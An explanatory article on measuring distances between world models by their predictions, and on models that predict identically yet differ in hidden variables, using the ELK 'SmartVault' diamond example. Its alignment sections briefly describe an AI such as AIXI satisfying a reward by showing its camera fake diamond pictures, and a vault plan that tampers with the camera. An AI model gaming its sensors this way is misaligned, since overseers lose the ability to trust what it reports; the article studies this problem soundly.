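# Predictive distance between world models, and models that predict alike but differ in what they say exists

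## What is a world model, and why measure the distance between two of them?

A world model is the part of an agent (a person, a robot, a piece of software) that represents its surroundings and lets it predict what it will perceive. A forecaster's picture of fronts and pressure systems and the part of a driving program that predicts the next few seconds of video are both world models. Two agents can have different models of the same place, and one agent can replace its model with a better one, so it helps to measure how far apart two models are. The usual way is to compare their predictions. A *predictive distance* is any measure of difference between models that depends only on the probabilities they assign to observations.

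Two models can agree on all of those probabilities and still contain quite different things behind the observations. The difference matters a good deal to an agent with preferences about those things, though hardly at all to one that only wants to forecast. The subject belongs partly to probability theory and partly to the philosophy of science. Much of the recent writing on it comes from AI safety researchers, because they want to give a machine goals that still hold when its picture of the world changes.

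### Histories, observations and what lies behind them

Formally, a world model is a tuple W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible histories of the world, each a complete account of what happens over some period. P is a probability distribution over those histories, which covers both the likely starting conditions and how things tend to develop. A history in which a stone falls upwards may belong to S but have almost no probability under P. Ω is the set of possible observation sequences, such as all the videos a certain camera could record. O is a map from S to Ω, and O(s) is what the agent would observe if history s were the true one. Any randomness in the sensors, such as a camera's flicker, is part of the history s. The tuple has no component for the agent's actions. The simplest way to handle them is to fix a plan and let W describe what happens under that plan.

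These four pieces yield the model's *observation distribution*, written Q_W. To find the probability of an observation sequence ω, add up the probabilities of all the histories that would produce it:

Q_W(ω) = Σ P(s), where the sum runs over every s in S with O(s) = ω.

Suppose a camera takes a single picture of a pedestal in a vault, where there should be a diamond. A model has three possible histories: the diamond is there and the camera works (probability 0.7), the diamond is gone and the camera works (0.2), or the diamond is gone and somebody has taped a photograph of it over the lens (0.1). The picture shows a diamond in the first and third histories, so Q_W gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 to "diamond" and 0.2 to "empty pedestal". An agent that sees a diamond in the picture can use Bayes' rule to conclude that the diamond is really there with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. But the agent can't work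 this out from the 0.8 alone, because probabilities of 0.5 for the diamond and 0.3 for the photograph would give the same total, and the agent's conclusion would then be 0.625.

Whether the diamond is on the pedestal is a *latent* (or hidden) variable, a quantity in the model that the agent does not observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) counts a variable as observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and as latent otherwise, so the same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. One of the paper's examples is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846.

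A model's *ontology* is the kinds of things and states that the elements of S describe. One model of the vault might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Another might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use this pair as an example of an easy translation, in which you search the points for the diamond and see which of the named places it is in.

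Other pairs of models have no such recipe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from two agents who have converged on the same distribution over some observables but explain them with different latent variables. They trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models with radically different internals can make exactly the same testable predictions. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are a function of the other's.

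### Values that depend on hidden things

A utility function U gives each outcome a number for how good it is. U is a *latent-defined value* if it is a function on S, the set of hidden states of the world, rather than on observations. The vault's owner has a utility function of this kind, because she wants the diamond to be in the vault and would not be satisfied by a convincing picture of it.

The essay *The Pointers Problem*, published on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that human values are mostly about hidden state, meaning facts about the world that a person may never observe. She can care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet, or hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, even if she can never find out. She can only act on her estimates of such facts, so the essay models her as maximising expected utility, with the expectation computed inside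 her own world model. But she cares about the facts themselves, so tricking her into a more favourable estimate would not give her what she wants.

The same gap exists when the agent is a machine. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, always tries to maximise the values that arrive on its reward channel. The article *Ontology identification* points out that asking AIXI for sensory pictures of diamonds can produce an agent that shows its webcam many pictures of diamonds instead of filling its environment with real ones.

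### When the ontology changes

A latent-defined value depends on S, which the agent may later replace. If an agent has a utility function U on the histories of W and then finds that another model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), predicts better, U is undefined on S′. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it no longer has an obvious way to score a state.

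A designer could prevent the crisis by not letting the agent change its first ontology, but de Blanc remarks that such an agent would not be very powerful. Stuart Armstrong, interviewed in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), describes the same problem as "model splintering", in which the concepts that define a goal break down. His example from physics is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought light travelled through. Sometimes a concept has no successor. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, that value doesn't refer to anything in the world.

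It is unclear how likely any of this is for real AI systems. Christiano and colleagues regard the clean physical cases, such as people using the standard model of physics while a machine uses string theory, as useful illustrations that are unlikely to occur. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and have no short description in human terms. At the extreme, they write, the best predictive model "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes", meaning variables such as "diamond" and "robber". Their method requires them to consider this worst case, but they are not predicting it.

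De Blanc's response is a procedure that maps the states of the new model onto states of the old one. A natural requirement for any such procedure is continuity, meaning that a small change to the model should change the values assigned to outcomes only a little. Models change slightly all the time as evidence comes in. If such a change could make a highly valued outcome worthless, the people who set the agent's goals would not know what goals they had given it, and its plans would depend on errors too small for anyone to notice.

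De Blanc sets a similar requirement. Two models are isomorphic if they differ only in how their states are labelled, and he requires that when two models are nearly isomorphic, the map between them should nearly be an isomorphism. He expects models to be nearly isomorphic in practice because both describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. This doesn't seem to follow, because two models may each match reality in little beyond the observations they predict, so their hidden parts may still differ.

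One can also object to continuity itself, because small discoveries sometimes should change a great deal. If the owner of the vault learns only that there is a photograph over the lens, she should completely revise her opinion of her fortune. A defender of continuity can fairly reply that this is a large change of model, because it moves a lot of probability from histories with a diamond to histories without one. The reply also shows that the requirement of continuity has no content until someone has settled which changes are small, which takes a distance between models.

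### Why predictions are the obvious candidate

A distance d is a *metric* if it obeys four rules. Everything is at distance zero from itself. Two different things are never at distance zero. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. Finally, d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. A *pseudometric* obeys the same rules, except that two different things can be at distance zero. For example, if the distance between two books is the difference in their page counts, two different novels of 300 pages are at distance zero.

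A distance between models lets us define continuity precisely. Let V(W) be the utility that an agent expects under the model W, which is the sum of P(s)·U(s) over all histories s. V is continuous at W if, for any positive tolerance, such as 0.01, there is a positive radius, possibly tiny, such that every model within that radius of W has an expected utility within the tolerance of V(W). The same V can be continuous under one distance and discontinuous under another, because the choice of distance determines which models fall inside the radius.

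When the ontology changes, S and S′ may have no members in common. In that case no history has a probability under both models, so P and P′ cannot be compared directly. The models' predictions about observations can still be compared. De Blanc notes that the set of possible percept sequences is one part of an agent's ontology that stays the same when the rest changes, and he treats the alphabet of sensor symbols as a fixed property of the agent's body. So however little W and W′ have in common internally, their observation distributions are defined over the same Ω, and probability theory has many tools for comparing such distributions. Comparing observations also fits the ordinary way of judging models, since *The Pointers Problem* observes that accuracy usually has no definition beyond how well a model estimates sense data.

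Ω stays fixed only as long as the sensors do. With his telescope, Galle made observations that no earlier astronomer could have made, and de Blanc lists replacing sensors among the problems his method leaves for others. Assuming that Ω is fixed is harmless for an agent that uses the same camera before and after it changes its world model.

De Blanc also considers defining the utility function itself on percepts, as AIXI does. Such an agent never has an ontological crisis, but he finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for this that the agent may try to manipulate. A predictive distance uses observations only to decide which models count as neighbours, and leaves the utility function on the hidden states, where the designer wants it. It is not obvious whether de Blanc's objection also applies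 to this more modest proposal, so a numerical example is useful.

### The vault

The case comes from a report by Christiano and colleagues, which introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or how to train an AI system to report what it believes about facts that its questioners cannot observe. They imagine a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The owners see only what the camera shows. A plan that looks good on camera might have swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera, and in one variant a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the report, simplifies the case to two worlds that produce identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has it and a hacked camera shows it as safe.

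A simplified version needs no actuators. Each day for n days, the camera sends one picture, which shows either a diamond (1) or an empty pedestal (0), so Ω is the set of all binary strings of length n. Utility is 1 if the diamond is really on the pedestal throughout, and 0 otherwise.

In model A, the camera shows the pedestal as it is. The diamond is there on all n days with probability 0.9 and absent on all n days with probability 0.1. In model B, the diamond is always gone, and a screen in front of the camera shows a diamond on all n days with probability 0.9 and an empty pedestal on all n days with probability 0.1. Model C is the same as A except that the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11.

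| Model | Behind the picture | Probability of n ones | Probability of n zeros | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Faithful camera | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | No diamond, a screen before the camera | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | Faithful camera | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Only model B contains a screen, but "the diamond is on the pedestal" has a plain meaning in all three models, so the utility function applies to each without translation. This makes the vault an easier case than a full ontological crisis, and if a distance handles values badly here, the difficulty of translation cannot be the reason. Between A and C, a hundredth of the probability moves and expected utility falls by a hundredth, which is how an agent with continuous values should respond to a small revision. Expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0 between A and B, even though both models assign the same probabilities to the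 pictures.

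## How do KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance compare two models' predictions?

Since A and B give the same probability to every sequence of pictures, every predictive distance between them is zero. A and C predict differently, and how far apart they are depends on the distance used, usually Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation or Wasserstein distance. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, reviewed ten such measures and gave examples in which the choice of measure affects whether, and how fast, one distribution converges to another. Below, Q and Q′ are the observation distributions of two models over the same set Ω of observation sequences.

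### Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to each sequence:

KL(Q‖Q′) = Σ Q(ω) ln(Q(ω)/Q′(ω)), where the sum runs over every ω in Ω.

The *likelihood ratio* Q(ω)/Q′(ω) measures how strongly the sequence ω favours the first model. An observer who sees ω should multiply their prior odds for the first model against the second by this ratio. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio when the sequences come from the first model. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

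Models A and C each allow only two videos, all diamonds or all empty pedestals, so the sum has two terms:

KL(A‖C) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.89) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.11) ≈ 0.010056 − 0.009531 = 0.000525 nats.

The terms nearly cancel. If A is true, the owner will probably see the diamond, which is very slight evidence for A over C, but one time in ten she will see the empty pedestal, which is stronger evidence for C. KL is never negative, and as *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) notes, it is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. A and B predict the same distribution, so KL(A‖B) = 0.

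KL also splits into one term per day. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first picture, times that of the second given the first, and so on, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The result is the *chain rule*:

KL(Q‖Q′) = Σ E[KL(Q(ω_t | ω_1 … ω_{t−1}) ‖ Q′(ω_t | ω_1 … ω_{t−1}))], where the sum runs over the days t = 1 to n.

Each term compares the two models' forecasts for day t, given everything observed before it, and E averages over possible pasts, weighted by their probability under the first model. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) obtains this form by applying the rule for two variables repeatedly. For A and C, the first day contributes the whole 0.000525. After the first picture, both models assign probability 1 to every later picture being the same, so the later terms are all zero and a year of video distinguishes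 A from C no better than a single picture does.

KL is a good measure of evidence, but it isn't a true distance because it isn't symmetric. KL(C‖A) is about 0.000540, close to the value in the other direction, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose another model assigns probability 1 to every picture showing a diamond. The divergence from that model to A is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. The divergence from A to that model is infinite, because A assigns probability 0.1 to a video of the empty pedestal, which the other model rules out and which would therefore refute it. If the other model instead assigned the empty pedestal a probability of one in a billion, the divergence from A would drop from infinity to about 1.75 nats, though the model's predictions would barely change.

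KL also fails the triangle inequality. Suppose three models with faithful cameras give probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 that the diamond is there throughout. KL is 0.021 from the first to the second and 0.041 from the second to the third, which add up to 0.062, but it is 0.144 from the first directly to the third. An agent that revises its model in small steps therefore can't bound the total change by adding up the KL of each step. Adding the divergences in the two directions makes KL symmetric, but *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out that the triangle inequality still generally fails. In this example, the symmetric sum is 0.216 between the first and third models, while the two steps through the second model total 0.103.

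### Total variation

An *event* is any set of observation sequences, such as all the videos in which the diamond is missing on at least three days. The total variation distance is the largest disagreement between two models about the probability of any event:

TV(Q, Q′) = max |Q(E) − Q′(E)| over all events E = ½ Σ |Q(ω) − Q′(ω)| over all ω in Ω.

Two models disagree most on the event made up of every sequence to which the first gives more probability than the second. For A and C this event is "a diamond every day", which has probability 0.9 under A and 0.89 under C, so their total variation distance is 0.01. The distance between A and B is zero.

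Total variation also measures how well an observer can tell the models apart. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a video is drawn from A or C, and an observer has to guess which model it came from. The best possible observer is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 50.5% here. Total variation lies between 0 and 1, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a metric on observation distributions. On world models it is only a pseudometric, because A and B are different models at distance zero.

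*Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For A and C the bound is √(0.000525/2) ≈ 0.016, and the true value is 0.01. A small KL therefore guarantees that the two models nearly agree about every event, but models that nearly agree about every event can still have a large KL. For example, the model that is certain of a diamond and its softened version are within one billionth of each other in total variation, yet KL from the softened version to the certain one is infinite. Pinsker's inequality also gives no information once KL reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes, because the bound is then at least 1 and total variation cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), is more informative there because its bound stays below 1 for any finite KL.

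### Wasserstein distance

KL and total variation ignore how similar two different sequences are. Compared with a video that shows the diamond every day, a video that lacks it on one day in a thousand counts as just as different as a video that never shows it. Wasserstein distance requires a *ground cost* ρ(ω, ω′), a distance between individual observation sequences. A natural choice for the vault is the share of days on which two videos differ. Two videos that differ on one day in a thousand are then 0.001 apart, and a video that shows the diamond every day and one that shows an empty pedestal every day are 1 apart.

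Imagine the first distribution as a pile of sand spread over Ω, with Q(ω) of the sand at ω. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of reshaping this pile into the second distribution, if moving an amount m of sand from ω to ω′ costs m·ρ(ω, ω′). A *coupling* describes one way to do the moving. It is a joint distribution for a pair of sequences (X, Y) in which X on its own follows Q and Y on its own follows Q′. Then

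W(Q, Q′) = min E[ρ(X, Y)] over all couplings of Q and Q′.

We can turn A's distribution into C's by moving 0.01 of the probability a distance of 1, from the video full of diamonds to the video full of empty pedestals, for a total of 0.01. We can check that no smaller total is possible with a second formula from Gibbs and Su. The Wasserstein distance is also the largest difference between the two models' expected values of h, where h is any function of the observations that changes by at most ρ(ω, ω′) between ω and ω′. The share of days showing a diamond is such a function. Its expected value is 0.9 under A and 0.89 under C, so the distance is at least 0.01.

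Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when the ground distance between any two different sequences is 1. Gibbs and Su note that it equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X and Y differ.

### When each day is independent

In A and C, the first picture determines all the others. Suppose instead that a museum borrows the diamond at random, independently each day, and that the camera is accurate. In model D the diamond is on the pedestal each day with probability 0.9, and in model E with probability 0.89. Over a single day D and E make the same predictions as A and C, but over longer periods the three measures behave differently from one another.

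Earlier pictures give no information about the next one, so by the chain rule each day now adds 0.000525 nats, and the KL divergence over n days is 0.000525n. If the world follows D, an observer who starts undecided needs about 5,700 days before the expected log-odds correspond to odds of 20 to 1 in favour of D.

Total variation tends to 1 as the number of days grows. The order of the pictures doesn't help tell D from E, so the observer only has to count the diamonds. Over 10,000 days, D leads her to expect about 9,000, with a standard deviation of 30, and E about 8,900, with a standard deviation of 31. If she guesses D whenever the count is above roughly 8,950, she will be wrong about 5% of the time, whichever model is correct. By the normal approximation, the total variation is about 0.90. KL is then 5.25, and the upper bound that Pinsker's inequality gives for total variation has been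 above 1, and so uninformative, since about day 3,800.

We can also show that the limit is 1. The overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum over all sequences of the smaller of the two probabilities, equals 1 − TV. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most Σ √(Q(ω)Q′(ω)). Gibbs and Su call this sum the *Hellinger affinity*. For n independent days, it equals the one-day value, √(0.9 × 0.89) + √(0.1 × 0.11) ≈ 0.99987, raised to the nth power. Since the one-day value is below 1, this power goes to zero as n grows, so TV goes to 1.

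The Wasserstein distance, with the share of differing days as its ground cost, stays at 0.01 however many days there are. One coupling pairs the two models' pictures so that on each day both show a diamond with probability 0.89, both show an empty pedestal with probability 0.10, and they disagree with probability 0.01. The expected share of differing days is then 0.01. No coupling can make it smaller, because the two models' expected shares of days with a diamond also differ by 0.01.

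| Models and number of days | KL (nats) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, any number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, any number | 0.000525 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D and E, 100 days | 0.0525 | about 0.13 | 0.01 |
| D and E, 10,000 days | 5.25 | about 0.90 | 0.01 |

### Horizon, discounting and ground cost

The total variation between D and E is close to 1 because somebody with a long enough record can almost always tell which model produced it. The Wasserstein distance is small because typical records from the two models look much alike. Over long periods, total variation is a poor guide to how much two models differ. For example, the total variation between D and a model in which the diamond is present on only one day in ten is also close to 1, while the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.8.

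So the horizon, the number of days compared, is part of the definition of the distance. Suppose one model predicts that the diamond will stay forever, another predicts that a thief will take it after exactly 1,000 days, and the camera is faithful in both. All three measures are zero over any horizon up to 1,000 days. Over 1,001 days, total variation is 1, KL is infinite, and the Wasserstein distance is about 0.001. The Wasserstein distance then rises gradually as the horizon grows, reaching 0.5 at 2,000 days.

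We can avoid choosing a cut-off by discounting later days. Let the ground cost give day t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), where γ is just below 1 and the weights over an infinite future add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the days after the thousandth have a total weight of about 0.00004, which is also the distance between the model with the thief and the model without one. The diamond's owner might not consider these models close. With γ = 0.9999, the distance is about 0.9. Discounting therefore replaces the choice of a horizon with the choice of γ, and the results are just as sensitive to γ.

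The ground cost must also be chosen. If it counts differing days instead of measuring their share, D and E are 0.01n days apart, or 100 days over a 10,000-day horizon. Counting days can also reverse which is larger for a pair of models, the Wasserstein distance or total variation. Gibbs and Su repeat an example from the mathematician R. M. Dudley that can be adapted to the vault. Suppose one model is certain of a diamond on all n days, and the other gives probability 1/n to an empty pedestal on all n days. As n grows, total variation shrinks to zero, but the Wasserstein distance stays at n × 1/n = 1 day.

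A designer could also compare the pictures pixel by pixel. If the diamond fills 1% of the frame, its theft changes each picture by at most 0.01, and the distance between A and C falls from 0.01 to at most 0.0001. A change in the vault's lighting alters every pixel, so it could change a picture by more than the theft does. The designer decides which differences between observations are important when setting the ground cost, because the two distributions don't determine this.

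### A Wasserstein distance that respects time

Even with a sensible ground cost, the ordinary Wasserstein distance compares whole records, as though the agent received all its observations at once. If the agent has to act between observations, it also matters how early it learns things. *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (Blanchet, Larsson and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example with two observations. Suppose the vault sends a light-meter reading in the evening, and the next morning sends 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone, each with probability ½. In the first process, the evening reading is always 0. In the second, it is a tiny positive number ε if the diamond will be there, and −ε if it will be gone.

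The ordinary Wasserstein distance between these processes, measured by how much the readings differ, is ε. Each record in one process can be paired with a record in the other that has the same morning reading and an evening reading that differs by ε. But in the second process the evening reading shows what the morning one will be. Suppose somebody offers the owner a gamble that pays her the morning reading and lets her withdraw after she sees the evening one. The gamble is worth 0 in the first process but ½ in the second, where she withdraws whenever the evening reading is negative. Its value in the second process stays at ½ however small ε is and drops to 0 only when ε reaches zero, although the Wasserstein distance goes smoothly to zero.

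This is an *optimal stopping* problem, in which somebody watching a process unfold must choose when to stop. To make values like this continuous, the *adapted* (or nested) Wasserstein distance allows only couplings that are causal in both directions. Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues (2021) explain in *Estimating Processes in Adapted Wasserstein Distance* that a coupling is *causal* from X to Y if, once we know X up to time t, the later part of X doesn't help predict Y at time t. The pairing that gave a small ordinary Wasserstein distance breaks this rule. In the first process the evening reading is always 0, so you would have to look ahead to the morning to decide whether to pair it with ε or −ε.

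For two time steps, Backhoff and colleagues give an equivalent formula:

AW = min E[ |X₁ − Y₁| + W(forecast after X₁, forecast after Y₁) ], over all couplings of the first readings.

In the example, the first readings differ by ε, and after them the morning's outcome still has even odds under the first process but is certain under the second. Turning even odds into certainty means moving half of the probability a distance of 2, which adds 1 to the distance. The adapted distance is therefore 1 + ε, which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. With more time steps, the calculation runs backwards from the end. For processes with finitely many branches, *Nested Sinkhorn Divergence To Compute The Nested Distance* (Pichler and Weinhardt, 2021) gives an algorithm that solves a small linear program for each pair of branching points at the last stage, then at the stage before it, and so on back to the start.

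Several fields arrived at this notion of closeness separately. In *All Adapted Topologies Are Equal*, Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2020) compared the adapted distance with definitions that Martin Hellwig had introduced in economics and David Aldous in probability theory. They proved that over a finite number of time steps, all of these definitions produce the same *topology*, which means that the same sequences of distributions converge to the same limits under each definition. A sequence converges in this topology exactly when its values converge for every optimal stopping problem whose payoff is bounded and depends continuously on the observations so far.

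The stricter, adapted distance is harder to learn from data. Suppose a model consists of N recorded sequences with equal probabilities. If the readings are continuous quantities, no two recordings will start with exactly the same reading, so in this model the first reading always determines the entire future. Backhoff and colleagues note that such a model may never approach the true process in adapted distance, however large N becomes. They therefore round the readings to a grid that gets finer as N grows, so that several recordings share a beginning. The rounded model does approach the true process, but slowly. With a single sensor, T time steps and forecasts that vary smoothly with past readings, their bound on the average error shrinks like N^(−1/(T+1)). With nine time steps, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many recordings.

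The distinction may not often matter for a real agent, because the example depends on a hint that can be arbitrarily faint. The vault's original pictures are always 1 or 0, so they can't contain a faint hint. Blanchet and colleagues proved that the adapted distance is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary distance, as long as the forecasts change in a controlled way (technically, are Lipschitz) when the past observations change. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the forecast swings from certain loss to certain safety as the evening reading moves from −ε to ε. Blanchet and colleagues also found that adding independent noise of a fixed size to every reading removes the difference between the topologies of the two distances, which makes sense because nobody can act on a hint much fainter than the noise in the light meter.

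The adapted distance is still a predictive distance. It accounts for how early some observations let the agent predict others, but the observation distribution already determines this, so the distance between A and B is zero.

### Computing the distance

We could add up the vault's probabilities by hand, but a model with many possible sequences needs an algorithm. The best-studied case is the *hidden Markov model* (HMM), in which an unseen state changes at random at each step and emits a visible symbol. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) studies the total variation distance between two such models' distributions over infinite sequences. One motivation is anonymity. If two users each leave a trail of symbols, the distance measures how well a spy who knows both users' habits can tell which of them left a given trail.

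They showed that the distance between infinite sequences is the limit of the distances between their first k symbols, which never decrease as k grows. For A and C the limit is 0.01 and for D and E it is 1. Even very small models can have awkward limits, as one of their examples shows. In terms of the vault, imagine a camera that each day sends a diamond with probability ½, sends an empty pedestal with probability ¼, or goes dark forever with probability ¼. In the rival model, the diamond has probability ¼ and the empty pedestal ½. The event on which these models disagree most is that the camera sends at least as many diamonds as empty pedestals before it goes dark. The distance turns out to equal the probability of an exact tie, which is

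Σ C(2m, m) (½ · ¼)^m · ¼ = ¼ / √(1 − ½) = √2/4 ≈ 0.354, where m runs over 0, 1, 2, …

Here there are m diamonds and m empty pedestals, which can arrive in C(2m, m) different orders. Every probability in the two models is a simple fraction, but the distance is irrational, so in general an algorithm can only approximate it.

Chen and Kiefer gave a procedure for computing lower and upper bounds that converge to the distance as k grows. The lower bound is the distance between the two models' predictions for the first k symbols. The upper bound comes from the hidden states that each model might be in after k symbols. Some of the probability on the first model's states can be matched with an equal amount on the second's that gives identical predictions from then on. The matched part can't help an observer tell the models apart, so the distance is at most 1 minus the largest amount that can be matched.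 Deciding whether the distance is exactly 0 or exactly 1 is easier and can be done in polynomial time.

The total variation distance between two HMMs can be approximated, but no algorithm can decide, for every pair of models and every threshold, whether the distance is greater than the threshold. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves this for HMMs that emit finite sequences. If the distance equals the threshold, even a very close approximation can't rule out that it is slightly greater. The proof starts from machines that read a word and accept it with some probability. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always decide whether such a machine accepts at least one word with probability above ½. From any machine of this kind, Kiefer builds two HMMs and a threshold such that the distance exceeds the threshold exactly when such a word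 exists. He left open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance is greater than *or equal to* a threshold.

Kiefer proved that even approximating the total variation distance is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. This holds even for models without loops, which produce sequences of limited length. The result applies to algorithms that must work for every pair of models and provide each extra digit of accuracy with little extra computation.

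Total variation is much easier to estimate if two decimal places are enough. For models without loops, which include any HMM that runs for a fixed number of days, Kiefer describes a sampling method. It draws sequences from the first model and records how often the second model assigns them a higher probability. It then draws from the second model and records how often the first assigns them at least as high a probability. The total variation is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates. By his bound, about 88,000 draws from each model are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws.

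Kiefer mentions that adding up the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, instead of the absolute differences, takes only polynomial time. But this easier distance may also be a worse one, because long sequences have tiny individual probabilities and squaring makes them much smaller. For D and E over 100 days, the sum of squares is less than one billionth, while the total variation is 0.13 and rising.

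## When do two different models predict exactly the same observations?

Two models are *observationally equivalent* over a set of observations if they give the same probability to every sequence in it, as models A and B of the vault do. There are many other ways to build such a pair, and the differences between the two models can range from details the owner could not care about to almost everything behind the pictures.

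Most of the theory is about hidden Markov models (HMMs). Three tables describe an HMM completely: how likely it is to start in each hidden state, how likely it is to move from each state to each other state, and how likely each state is to emit each symbol.

### Building an equivalent model

The simplest way to make a different model with the same predictions is to rename the states. If we swap the names of states 1 and 2 and reorder all three tables to match, only the labels change. Adding a state that the model never enters is almost as simple.

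A modeller can also split one state in two, for example by dividing "the diamond is there" into "there, with the guard awake" and "there, with the guard asleep". If the guard has no effect on the pictures or on the chance of a theft, the predictions stay the same however the modeller divides the probability between the two new states. Faigle and Schönhuth (2008), in *Efficient Tests for Equivalence of Hidden Markov Processes and Quantum Random Walks*, give a minimal example in which a model with one hidden state and a model with two both emit the letter "a" forever. Berlian Setiawaty notes that a model has infinitely many equivalents if they may have more states than the minimum.

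Merging states reverses a split. States can merge into groups if all the states in a group emit symbols with the same probabilities and have the same total probability of moving into each group. Computer scientists call such a grouping a *bisimulation*. Two models are *bisimilar* if, when we pool their states and sort them into as few groups as this rule allows, both models start in each group with the same probability.

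Bisimilar models always make the same predictions, but some equivalent models are not bisimilar. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, use a pair of models that differ only in when a random choice happens. To apply this to the vault, suppose the lens cap is on for Monday's and Tuesday's pictures and off for Wednesday's. In one model, a thief takes the diamond on Sunday night with probability ½. In the other, the thief takes it on Tuesday night with probability ½. Both models predict two dark pictures and then even odds of a diamond or an empty pedestal. But only the Sunday model has a state on Monday in which the diamond is already gone, so merging can't turn one model into the other. An owner who values each day that the diamond is in place expects 1.5 such days out of three under the Sunday model and 2.5 under the Tuesday model.

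### Two coins and a switch

One model of a fair coin has a single hidden state. Another has a hidden state that alternates between p and q, with probability ½ of heads in either state. Given the second model's starting state, its hidden state can follow only one path, and each toss along that path contributes a factor of ½. Any particular sequence of n tosses therefore has probability (½)ⁿ under both models.

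Suppose p means that the diamond is in the vault, q means that it is in a museum across town, and the camera is so faulty that each picture is a coin toss. An owner who cares about the share of days the diamond spends in the vault can calculate it from the alternating model, where it is about one half, but not from the single-state coin, which has no variable for the diamond's location.

A hidden state can be undetectable even if, unlike the one in this example, it affects every observation. Suppose a hidden switch takes one of two positions at random each day, independently of the day before, and the day's toss lands heads with probability 0.9 in one position and 0.1 in the other. Heads then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 each day, and the days are independent, so this model also predicts a fair coin. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the same predictions, so no number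 of tosses could reveal which pair is right.

The switch would become detectable if it also controlled a second coin. If the switch sets each coin's probability of heads to 0.9 or 0.1, and the coins then land independently, both land heads with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The probability would be 0.25 for two unconnected fair coins, and 0.34 if the switch used 0.8 and 0.2 instead. Two models are therefore equivalent only relative to a stated set of observations. Wandell (1974) makes the general point that when data leave some parameters of a Markov model undetermined, only a new kind of experiment can help, not more data of the same kind.

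### Rotating the hidden variables

In the coin and switch examples one model has more hidden structure than the other. Two models can also have the same number of hidden variables and disagree about what they are. In a Gaussian factor model, a vector of sensor readings x comes from a vector of hidden quantities z:

x = Mz + noise.

The hidden quantities are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and the matrix M records how strongly each sensor responds to each of them. The noise is also normal, with covariance matrix Ψ. The readings then have a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance MMᵀ + Ψ, and these two facts determine the distribution completely. Now replace M by MR, where R is a rotation. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

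(MR)(MR)ᵀ = MRRᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ,

and the predictions don't change at all.

Rotating the latents does change what "the first latent" means. Suppose there are two sensors, each with noise of variance 1. One reads 2z₁ plus noise, and the other reads z₂ plus noise. If R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the rotated model's first latent corresponds to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 in the original. Suppose the sensors read 2.5 and −3. The original model's best estimates are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1.5, so its first latent is well above average. The rotated model's estimate of its first latent is (1 − 1.5)/√2, or about −0.35, which is below average. An agent that wants the first latent to be high would therefore be pleased with these readings if it used the original model, but disappointed if it used the rotated one.

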